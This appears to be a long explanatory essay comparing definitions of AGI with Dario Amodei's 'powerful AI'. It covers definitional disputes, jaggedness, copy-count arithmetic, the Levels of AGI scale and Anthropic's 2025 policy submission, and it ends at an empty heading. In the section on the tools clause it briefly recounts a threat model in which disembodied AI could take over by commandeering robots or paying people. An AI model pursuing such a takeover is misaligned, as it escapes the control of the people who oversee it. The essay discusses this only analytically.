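# Defining powerful AI by what it can do: how capability-based definitions compare with AGI in forecasting and policy

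## What AGI has meant and why people look for other terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known name for AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. AI companies call it their goal, forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, and lawyers and officials have put it into contracts and policy documents. But some define it by economically valuable work, others by cognitive tasks, and others by how quickly a system learns. Whether AGI already exists or is years away can depend on the definition.

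Some people have therefore looked for another term. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" because he thinks AGI is overhyped, according to Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*. In 2024 he defined powerful AI by listing six properties such a system would have. This is a capability-based definition, meaning that it describes what a system can do and leaves aside how it works, what it cost to train and how it affects society. Whether such a list improves on AGI depends on what was wrong with the term AGI.

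### A contrast with narrow AI

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was writing about future arms races and wanted a name for AI that could replace human brains in industry and war. He defined such systems as ones that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. They would not have to be conscious or work like a brain. His examples of their uses were running a mine, piloting an airplane, and planning a battle. He also noted that people could copy such a machine without giving each copy a 20-year education, and could network large numbers of them to work on a single problem. Amodei's list, written 27 years later, also includes speed and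 cooperating copies.

The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title was too controversial, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but that made existing systems sound weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only years later. He also saw weaknesses in the new name, writing that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

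This hardly mattered to the term's first users, who wanted it mainly as a contrast to "narrow" AI, which did one thing, such as filtering spam or playing chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AGI as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, by researchers who felt that their field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that cast everyone else's research as frivolous. In both accounts the term named an ambition, and nothing that anyone could build in 2005 came close to meeting any definition of it.

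### Where current definitions differ

People who use the term now need a threshold for what counts as AGI, and they set it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, from Google DeepMind (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), defines it as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence, but what is AGI* (O'Brien, 2024), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says he uses the term for AI that is at least as good as people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do".

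In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 One Useful Thing article on a new Anthropic model, the management professor Ethan Mollick compares AI with most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, thinks all of these definitions measure the wrong thing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which follows his account, defines AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans".

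| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | How many | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unspecified | Economically valuable work | Most | Outperform, with high autonomy |
| Dragan and colleagues | Unspecified | Cognitive tasks | Most | Match or exceed |
| Hinton, in O'Brien | Unspecified | Cognitive tasks | Nearly all | Match or exceed |
| Mollick, in One Useful Thing | Most experts | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Most | Match or exceed |
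| Chollet, in ARC Prize | Humans in general | Problems new to the system and unforeseen by its developers | No count | Learn as efficiently |

Only Mollick specifies which humans the system is measured against. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "humans" could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average, and that some writers seem to have the whole of humanity in mind. Most adults cannot draft a contract at all, so an AI that drafts one better than a randomly chosen adult has achieved far less than one that does it better than the best commercial lawyers. "Outperform" is also stricter than "match". An AI exactly as good as people at every job, at a hundredth of the cost, would fail OpenAI's definition, read literally, even though it would transform the economy.

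The tasks used to define AGI have changed over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots then turned out to be much harder to build than chess programs. According to Mitchell, once this became obvious, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and narrowed to cognitive ones, then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's definition is a partial exception because it refers to economically valuable work, much of which is physical, such as lifting, driving, cooking and nursing. A system without a body could meet Google DeepMind's definition but fail OpenAI's solely because it can't do physical work.

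AI could do "most" tasks years before it can do "nearly all" of them if the last tasks are the hard ones. It is also unclear what to count, since half of all tasks, half of all working hours and half of all wages would each give a different threshold. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) is more careful and grades systems by level instead of drawing one line, but it still leaves open which tasks to include.

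Chollet disagrees more fundamentally. He argues that a developer can produce skill at any given task with enough training data, so high scores may reflect what the developer put in and reveal little about how the system would handle something new. Suppose a company trained a model on vast records of every common occupation. It might outperform people at most paid work but still be slow to learn a new kind of work. It would then meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not Chollet's. The reverse would be true of a system that learned quickly but started out knowing almost nothing, at least until it had time to learn. The first system matters more to someone worried about job losses, while Chollet's definition is more useful to someone asking whether AI can make discoveries that nobody prepared it for.

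People who use the same definition of AGI can still disagree about whether a system meets it. The policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed. She and others thought the model plainly did not meet that definition.

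### Jaggedness and the "fuzzy cloud"

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term "AGI" has outlived its usefulness because of jaggedness, the unevenness of AI abilities. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, a system would have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, described the systems of 2026 as superhuman at reading and recalling text, expert at coding tasks several hours long, and worse than nearly anyone at running a project that lasts more than about two days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

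Where AI falls short of people changes quickly. By November 2026, Mollick could get Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small light-up keypad into a console with six working games from a single prompt, though he knew of no public instructions for the keypad. He still called the model only "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it remained well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Simple errors and hallucinations no longer explained the shortfall, and he found the remaining gaps harder to describe.

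Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" because the term covers many related concepts, none of them central. She doesn't object to fuzziness itself, since love and justice are fuzzy too, and a fuzzy term can still point people in the same general direction while the technology is far off. But current systems already meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so one listener thinks of a chatbot with tools while another imagines AI that could run civilisation without people. Toner would have retired the word as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that no earlier system had been, though it was below human level at most things.

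Public statements from 2026 support her point. In February four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that human-level machine intelligence had arrived. Their case, as summarised by Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, is that general intelligence requires breadth and depth, not perfection or universality. In September Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

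A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide (*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). He uses a stricter definition, which Toner lists as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. In April he had named several that he thought were missing, including continual learning and reliable memory. One missing ability is enough to rule a system out under his definition, but not under "breadth and depth, not perfection".

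Hinton is less charitable to the sceptics. He told O'Brien in 2024 that people twenty years earlier would have accepted GPT-4 as generally intelligent, because it could answer almost any question sensibly, and that they changed the test once a machine could pass it. He may well be right about the history, but that does not count against Toner, because a term whose test keeps changing is no use for telling anyone what to expect.

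OpenAI itself now uses the term "AGI" less. Its 2018 charter defines the term and uses it twelve times, while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by the company's chief executive, uses it twice and does not define it.

Toner finds that people have used the term "AGI" for two purposes. One is to predict a phase change, after which things will be very different from how they are now. For this purpose, she recommends naming the milestone that would trigger the change and explaining why it would. Fully automated AI research and development might set off an explosion in capabilities. AI as adaptable as humans might cause massive, lasting job losses. AI that no longer needed people to supply its energy and chips could do without them. These milestones would have different consequences, and the phrase "after AGI" doesn't specify which one is meant.

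People also use "AGI" to convey that AI progress has a high ceiling and that today's systems are nowhere near it. For this purpose, Toner suggests a plain description ("far more capable than what we have today") or the word "superintelligence", which roughly means AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. She admits that "superintelligence" is also vague, but thinks it is still far enough off for the word to be useful.

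That advice may not last. On November 22, 2026, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that fully self-driving cars still do not exist, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* records the exchange, which repeats the disagreement over AGI, including whether physical tasks should count.

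### Four kinds of alternative

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. To compare these terms with AGI, it helps to sort them by what someone would have to examine to tell whether a system meets the definition.

A capability-based definition classifies a system by what it can do. Amodei's definition of powerful AI is of this kind, and so are most definitions of AGI. The main difference is that he lists capabilities, while they use a summary phrase such as "most cognitive tasks." OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, but it too concerns what systems can do, so a system could qualify before anyone has put it to work.

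Some definitions are based on AI's observed economic or social effects. The standard example is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND. People can use such a definition without settling what intelligence is, but they can't confirm that AI has met it until the change has begun, and the change may not appear in the expected figures. Toner reports that some of the people who have thought hardest about the question expect huge transformations that economic statistics might not register, so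 she would rather watch something like energy use.

Input-based definitions classify a system by what went into it, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Sarma and colleagues understand why officials like this approach, since inputs can be easier to observe than abilities. But they call it crude because the same amount of compute can yield different capabilities, and developers can aim to stay just under a threshold.

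The last kind identifies a specific danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, ties stricter safety measures to particular dangerous capabilities, whether or not the model is general. The reason, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that a system that falls short of AGI on every definition might still pose serious risks in cybersecurity or biological research. A threshold set at AGI would trigger safety measures too late for those risks.

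The best kind of definition depends on its purpose, and the Institute for Law & AI distinguishes three purposes: building advanced AI, studying its effects and regulating it. When a term is used in law, courts in many jurisdictions read it by its ordinary meaning, which may not be what the experts who proposed it had in mind. This is a further problem for "AGI", which hardly has an ordinary meaning.

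### Why two different dates can both be right

Definitions also differ in which moment they refer to. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The capability first exists when a system gains it, probably inside the company that built the system and possibly without outsiders being able to confirm it. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

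The stages can be far apart. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades to appear. AI may well move faster, because companies can distribute software almost instantly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and because a capable enough AI could help with its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that AI will take as long.

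Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. They may not disagree at all, since the computer scientist is predicting when the first stage will arrive and the economist is predicting the third. Clearer terms would not remove every such dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they use the same definition.

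The stages call for different preparations. Safety and security measures have to be timed to the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm long before it is widely used. Education and labour policy can be timed to the third, which leaves more time to watch what happens and adjust.

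## The definition of powerful AI, clause by clause

Dario Amodei published his definition of powerful AI in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good AI could do for health, poverty, government and work. He wanted to predict the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so he had to say what would count as its arrival. He left aside when that would happen, and he offered the definition as a working assumption open to disagreement, not as a test.

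He has in mind a model that probably resembles today's large language models, though it might have a different architecture or consist of several interacting models. It has six properties:

1. Intelligence: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
2. Interfaces: it has every interface open to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access.
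3. Autonomy: it can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary.
4. Tools: it has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. Scale and speed: the resources used to train it can run millions of copies, which absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
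6. Cooperation: the copies can work on unrelated tasks, or together on one task as people would.

He summarizes the definition as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about the risks.

### Why he avoids "AGI"

In a footnote, Amodei calls AGI an imprecise term that has gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He attributes the baggage to the small community that discusses radical AI futures in terms of uploaded minds, space exploration and cyberpunk. He thinks this tone makes people take claims about AI's future less seriously and carries unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He is also put off by company leaders who talk about the post-AGI world like prophets leading their people to salvation.

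Schacht, in *Dario on AGI*, records a different objection from an interview. Someone in 1995 could have predicted that supercomputers would one day sequence the genome, but there was no moment at which computers became "super". Amodei sees AI progress as a similarly smooth curve. That view fits poorly with his own definition, which he introduced as the threshold from which to start measuring time. Defining powerful AI by a list of properties reduces the problem, because a system can gain some of them before others, but a forecast about the decade after powerful AI still needs a start date.

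The same footnote gives another name, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", which fits the list poorly. Expert level is a lower bar than Nobel laureate level, writing novels is neither science nor engineering, and the name doesn't suggest millions of copies. The name would suit a narrower milestone that biologists and engineers could each judge in their own field.

### Smarter than whom, and at what

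The intelligence clause specifies which humans to compare the system with, which most definitions of AGI leave open. Amodei chose people near the very top, Nobel Prize winners. But there is no Nobel Prize in programming, mathematics or engineering, and a laureate in chemistry may not write well. Presumably he means the best people in each field, though a reader could also take him to mean a single laureate attempting every field, which is a much lower standard. He doesn't say what the "relevant" fields are relevant to. If he means scientific progress, it is odd to include writing, and if he means work in general, the list is missing law, management and teaching.

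He gives three examples of what such a system could do: prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, and write difficult codebases from scratch. Outsiders could check the first most reliably, because mathematicians or proof-checking software can verify a proof. But unsolved theorems range from minor results that nobody has bothered to prove to famous problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, and he doesn't say which kind he means. Outsiders can also run a codebase to see whether it works, but whether it counts as "difficult" is a matter of judgement, and there is no procedure for checking whether a novel is extremely good.

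The interface clause contains what may be the strictest sentence in the whole definition. Most of the clause is easy to satisfy, and anyone with access to a product can see whether it handles video or controls a mouse. But Amodei adds that the system performs every task these interfaces allow, including making videos, ordering materials and giving directions to people, with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". On a literal reading, an AI that outdid every living biologist but made mediocre films would satisfy the intelligence clause, which covers only "most" fields, and fail the interface clause.

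### Working like an employee

The autonomy clause rules out a system that only answers questions, but it doesn't specify whether a task's length is the time the system takes or the time a person would need. A system that works at ten times human speed for a full week, day and night, does what would take a person 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. If "weeks" refers to the time a person would need, a one-week task is only 40 hours of work, and the same system would finish it in four hours. The two readings differ by a factor of 42, or by 420 for a system at the top of Amodei's speed range.

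Amodei probably means human time. In 2026 he cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability. The clause seems to imply a higher success rate, since few employers would call someone smart who failed at half of their assignments, but it gives no figure for how often the system may fail or how many questions it may ask along the way.

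"As a smart employee would" also implies abilities that Amodei does not list. An employee in the third week of a project remembers the first two and has learned from them. Demis Hassabis treats continual learning and reliable memory as separate requirements for AGI. Whether Amodei's definition requires them depends on how strictly one reads "employee". An outsider could test the clause by giving a system real projects, but having people do the same projects for comparison would be slow and expensive.

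A system need not lift or carry anything itself to satisfy the tools clause, so LeCun's point that AI still cannot drive the way a teenager can would not by itself rule it out. The system must be able to operate existing machines, which a laboratory could test by connecting it to some. Amodei doesn't say which machines or how well it must operate them, and his remark that it could "in theory" design its own robots is too vague to test. He needs the clause for his argument about risk. In the 2026 essay, he considers the objection that geniuses without bodies could not take over the world, and replies that they could commandeer existing robots such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or pay people.

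### How many workers are in the country

The scale clause has the only hard numbers in the definition. They are easier to picture as a workforce. A copy can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so

copies × speed × (168 ÷ 40) = full-time workers.

One million copies at ten times human speed are equivalent to 1,000,000 × 10 × 4.2, or 42 million workers. *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the full-time US workforce at 135 million, so the low end of the clause equals almost a third of it.

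Other forecasts give similar figures. In *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated that a model in 2030 would work five times as fast as people. *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a response to his forecast, cites his estimate of at least one million copies running in parallel. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing resources.

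Amodei's later figure is harder to reconcile with the 42 million. In the 2026 essay, he asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million people appears, all of them more capable than any Nobel laureate. The two numbers are close enough to look like results of the same calculation, but he also gives the country a separate tenfold speed advantage.

| Case | Number | Speed | Full-time workers |
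|---|---|---|---|
| Scale clause, low end | 1 million copies | 10 times human | 42 million |
| AI 2027 | 1 million copies | 50 times human | 210 million |
| One million copies at top speed | 1 million copies | 100 times human | 420 million |
| 2026 essay, 40-hour week | 50 million people | 10 times human | 500 million |
| 2026 essay, day and night | 50 million people | 10 times human | 2.1 billion |

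The thought experiment of 2026 describes a workforce 12 to 50 times as large as the low end of the definition printed just above it. Amodei also writes there that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", which is beyond the top of his own range. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he spoke of 100 million geniuses. These are illustrations, and he admits that the analogy is imperfect. But the headline of the Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, said that every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Amodei had imagined only one such country, and the 50 million is not part of his definition.

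Worker totals also don't distinguish between having more copies and having faster ones. If a project has ten steps and each depends on the one before, ten copies finish it no sooner than one, while a single copy at ten times the speed finishes the thinking in a tenth of the time. Neither makes cells grow faster, and Amodei puts the speed of the outside world first among the things that limit what intelligence can achieve. The 42 million figure measures thinking, and the amount of science produced could be far smaller.

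Amodei's interview with Douthat also suggests why the definition needs numbers. He doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses, because he expects diminishing returns to intelligence. If he is right, it makes sense to set the intelligence bar at the level of a very good human and get the rest of the power from copies and speed.

### Can anyone check the scale clause?

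The speed clause is simple to check. Amodei notes that the systems of 2024 could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. *Counting AGIs* reports that people read about 238 words a minute and type about 52. For a 500-word page, those systems were therefore roughly 60 times faster than people at reading and 30 times faster at writing, well within his range.

The number of copies is harder to estimate. *Counting AGIs* retraces an estimate for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He assumed that training the model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the chips could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The model needs about 10¹² operations to produce one token (a piece of a word), so the same chips could produce 3 million tokens per second. If a person reads, writes and thinks at a combined 10 tokens per second, the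 chips could run 300,000 copies at human speed.

Every step of this is debatable, and small changes add up. *Counting AGIs* estimates anywhere from about 7,800 to 5.9 million copies using one method, admittedly its least favored, depending on which past model it extrapolates from and how many tokens it treats as equivalent to one person.

Outsiders' estimates of the number of existing systems are not much more precise. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could match on tasks that AI can already do. Dividing GPT-5's daily output by the speed of human thought gave 80 million. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks of known length gave between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

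Hardware is not the main source of this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had computing capacity equivalent to 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. An outsider can therefore know a company's computing capacity to within a factor of about two and still not know how many workers it amounts to, even to within a factor of several hundred.

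The cooperation clause is even harder to check. Outsiders can run a few dozen copies on a shared project, but only the developer or a very large customer could test a million. The clause also sets no standard beyond "the same way humans would collaborate", and some human organisations collaborate far better than others.

### What a chip shortage would do

Amodei's definition is only partly capability-based. Intelligence and autonomy are abilities of the model, but interfaces and the control of tools depend largely on product design, since a company can give a model internet access or withhold it for safety. The number of copies depends on how many chips are available.

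Whether a model counts as powerful AI depends partly on how many copies of it can run. *Counting AGIs* considers a war between China and Taiwan that cuts off the supply of new chips and leaves companies with the ones they already have. If those chips could run only 50,000 copies of a model, it would not be powerful AI, even if it beat Nobel laureates in every field and ran laboratories without help. The same model would become powerful AI when more chips arrived, without learning anything new.

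Ability and scale can also conflict. Many models do better when they spend longer thinking, which uses more chips per copy. If a system needed to produce a thousand tokens where a person needs one, the same hardware would support a thousandth as many human equivalents. A developer might then have to choose between a few copies that meet the intelligence clause and millions that don't.

The clause causes a stranger problem when training becomes more efficient, because it refers to the resources used to train the model. If a company found a way to train the same model on a tenth of the chips, those chips could run only a tenth as many copies. Under a literal reading, the more efficient company would be further from having powerful AI. Amodei presumably means all the computing capacity available to the developer, but that is also hard to determine. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own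 very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, and paying customers already use much of it.

Including hardware in the definition makes sense for Amodei's purpose, which was to predict effects on the world. Those effects depend heavily on how many copies of the AI are running. Tens of millions of brilliant AIs could change the economy quickly, but a handful would leave most of it as it was. The hardware clause is a mistake for judging danger, though, because a single copy that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would be a serious threat even if chips were too scarce to run more.

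### The version for the White House

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for the government's AI Action Plan. A section of the submission (Anthropic, 2025) explains what the company means by "powerful AI" and refers readers to Amodei's essay, but its definition is noticeably different from the one in the essay.

| Property | Essays of 2024 and 2026 | Submission of 2025 |
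|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including writing | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; no mention of writing |
| Interfaces | Everything a remote worker has, with more skill than the most capable humans | Everything a digital worker has; no standard of skill |
| Autonomy | Hours, days or weeks, like a smart employee | Hours, days or weeks, like a highly capable employee |
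| Tools | Controls existing equipment and could in theory design its own | Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools |
| Scale and speed | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Absent |
| Cooperation | Copies work separately or together | Absent |

Nearly every change makes the definition easier to meet. A system now qualifies if it equals the laureates, and it no longer has to write novels or outperform the best humans at every remote task. The submission also leaves out the number of copies, so a single running copy would be enough, even if a chip shortage prevented more. In some ways this is a better definition, because it comes closer to describing only what a system can do. But Anthropic kept the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which doesn't fit a definition that one copy can meet.

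The timing also became firmer. In his 2024 essay, Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic's submission says it could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", though the introduction says without qualification that it will be built during the current administration. Within five months of the essay, Anthropic wrote in the summary on its website that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this to the essay, which had presented that timing only as a possibility.

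The definition has little to do with what Anthropic asked for. The requests include hardware, which had been dropped from the definition, in a form that is much easier to count. Anthropic wanted countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted to reduce the number of chips that some countries could order without review, which was then 1,700 H100s, and to add 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. Officials could do all of this without deciding whether any system was powerful AI.

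When the submission does use the term in a request, the usage is loose. Anthropic urged the government to build the capacity to test "powerful AI models". As evidence, it cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which answered most questions about such weapons. Neither was close to Nobel level. The loose usage made more sense, because a government that waited for a system that met the written definition would start testing far too late.

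The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments (House Science Committee, 2026). In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, and singled out the faster permits for data centres and energy. Amodei seems wary of fixed lines in policy. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, he says Anthropic's voluntary safety rules have repeatedly turned out too rigid, drawing lines that seemed important beforehand but silly in retrospect.

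### Does it sound any less like science fiction?

Arena's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, an otherwise fairly admiring magazine essay from early 2025, doubts that the term "powerful AI" avoids the associations that "AGI" carries. Hardly anyone outside the AI community associates "AGI" with anything, but they will think of science fiction when they hear of a machine that is smarter than a Nobel laureate, thinks many times faster than a person and runs in millions of copies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise lists "geniuses in a data center" among the images AI companies have used to promote AGI.

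Amodei's definition surely does sound like science fiction. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz replies that any future with powerful AI is bound to sound that way, and that the resemblance is no evidence against it. He calls "powerful AI" a fine alternative to AGI, but gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He and Amodei disagree about the date but are talking about the same thing, which is often not true of people arguing about AGI.

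Amodei could also reply that he objected to the unstated assumptions that come with the term "AGI", not to how strange it sounded. With a list, a sceptic can accept the autonomy clause, reject the million copies, and explain why, which is not possible with a single term like "AGI".

In his slogan, Amodei calls powerful AI a "country", which suggests something with interests, a government and rivals. His 2026 essay goes on to ask what this country intends and whether it is hostile. Those may be good questions about AI, but the word "country" prompts them before anyone has shown that millions of copies serving different customers would act as one. Amodei also doesn't consistently avoid science fiction. His 2024 essay closes with an Iain M. Banks novel, for which he apologises in a footnote, and his 2026 essay opens with the film *Contact*.

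### The undefined word "intelligence"

A more technical objection is that Amodei has replaced one vague term with another, since the first clause depends on the word "smarter". In a footnote he defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems across diverse domains, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether this is a single factor behind many skills or a collection of separate abilities, and leaves that question "for another time". The 2026 essay repeats the definition without the footnote.

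The computer scientist Julian Togelius has argued that general intelligence cannot be defined. Togelius (2025) points out that if it means the ability to solve every possible problem in a fixed time, the No Free Lunch theorem rules it out, because no method does better than the others across all possible problems. Also, no one knows how to describe the set of all possible problems.

Amodei can avoid most of this because he names particular fields and achievements, and a claim about biology or programming does not depend on performance on all possible problems. He also doesn't need to settle the dispute among psychologists over whether intelligence is a single general factor or a collection of separate abilities. If the abilities are separate, people can examine the fields one at a time, and if there is a single factor, success in some fields should predict success in the rest.

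The reply works only for the fields he names, and his list ends in "etc.", which leaves the other fields unspecified. It also works better for finished products than for the judgement behind them. Two people could agree about every proof and program a system had produced and still disagree about whether it was smarter than a laureate, because one of them thinks a great scientist's main gift is knowing which problem to work on.

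## Scales that compare AI with human abilities

Amodei gave up on the term AGI, but other researchers have kept it and tried to make it measurable by comparing AI with people, ability by ability. Google DeepMind published a scale of levels in 2023 and a plan for testing cognitive abilities in 2026. In October 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed scoring AI from 0 to 100%.

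### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) draws six principles from nine existing definitions of AGI. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works, and should cover both how well it performs and the range of tasks it can do. It should include learning new skills but not physical tasks. It should count abilities even if the system hasn't been deployed, use tasks that people value in real life, and set out stages of progress rather than a single endpoint.

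The result is a grid with two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard, and the grid divides it into two columns, narrow and general.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
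| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being tested, so a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This standard is more specific than most definitions of AGI, but it is harder to meet for some skills than for others. A system can match the median adult who plays chess by playing weakly, but to match the median adult who can perform heart surgery, it has to be as good as a heart surgeon.

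A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots to be Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, and so classed them as "Emerging AGI". According to Todd, their paper's 2025 update still puts AI at that level.

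Morris and colleagues also use the scale to sort other definitions, matching OpenAI's charter with Virtuoso and many of the others with Competent. The intelligence clause in Amodei's definition of powerful AI would rank higher, somewhere between Virtuoso and Superhuman, because it compares AI with Nobel Prize winners. In a field with 100,000 working scientists, 1,000 are in the top 1%, and far fewer have a Nobel Prize.

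Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the scale in *Import AI 348* (Clark, 2023). He hoped that people could now answer policy questions about the meaning of AGI by pointing to it, since rough human performance is measurable. But it is measurable only for a known list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues chose not to provide one. They left open which tasks count, whether any are compulsory, and what share a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but probably not 100%, because people have gaps too. Anyone can show that a system falls short by finding things that people can typically do and it can't, but showing that it qualifies would take a broad set of tests that testers would have to keep adding to.

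Autonomy has a separate scale of six levels, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works alone. A more capable system makes the higher levels possible, but people decide which one to use. For example, a learner taking a driving test will still have to drive even when cars can drive themselves anywhere. OpenAI and Amodei, by contrast, include autonomy in their definitions. The advantage of keeping autonomy separate is that a company can't avoid the label "AGI" merely by having an employee approve each step.

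### Generality as a matter of degree

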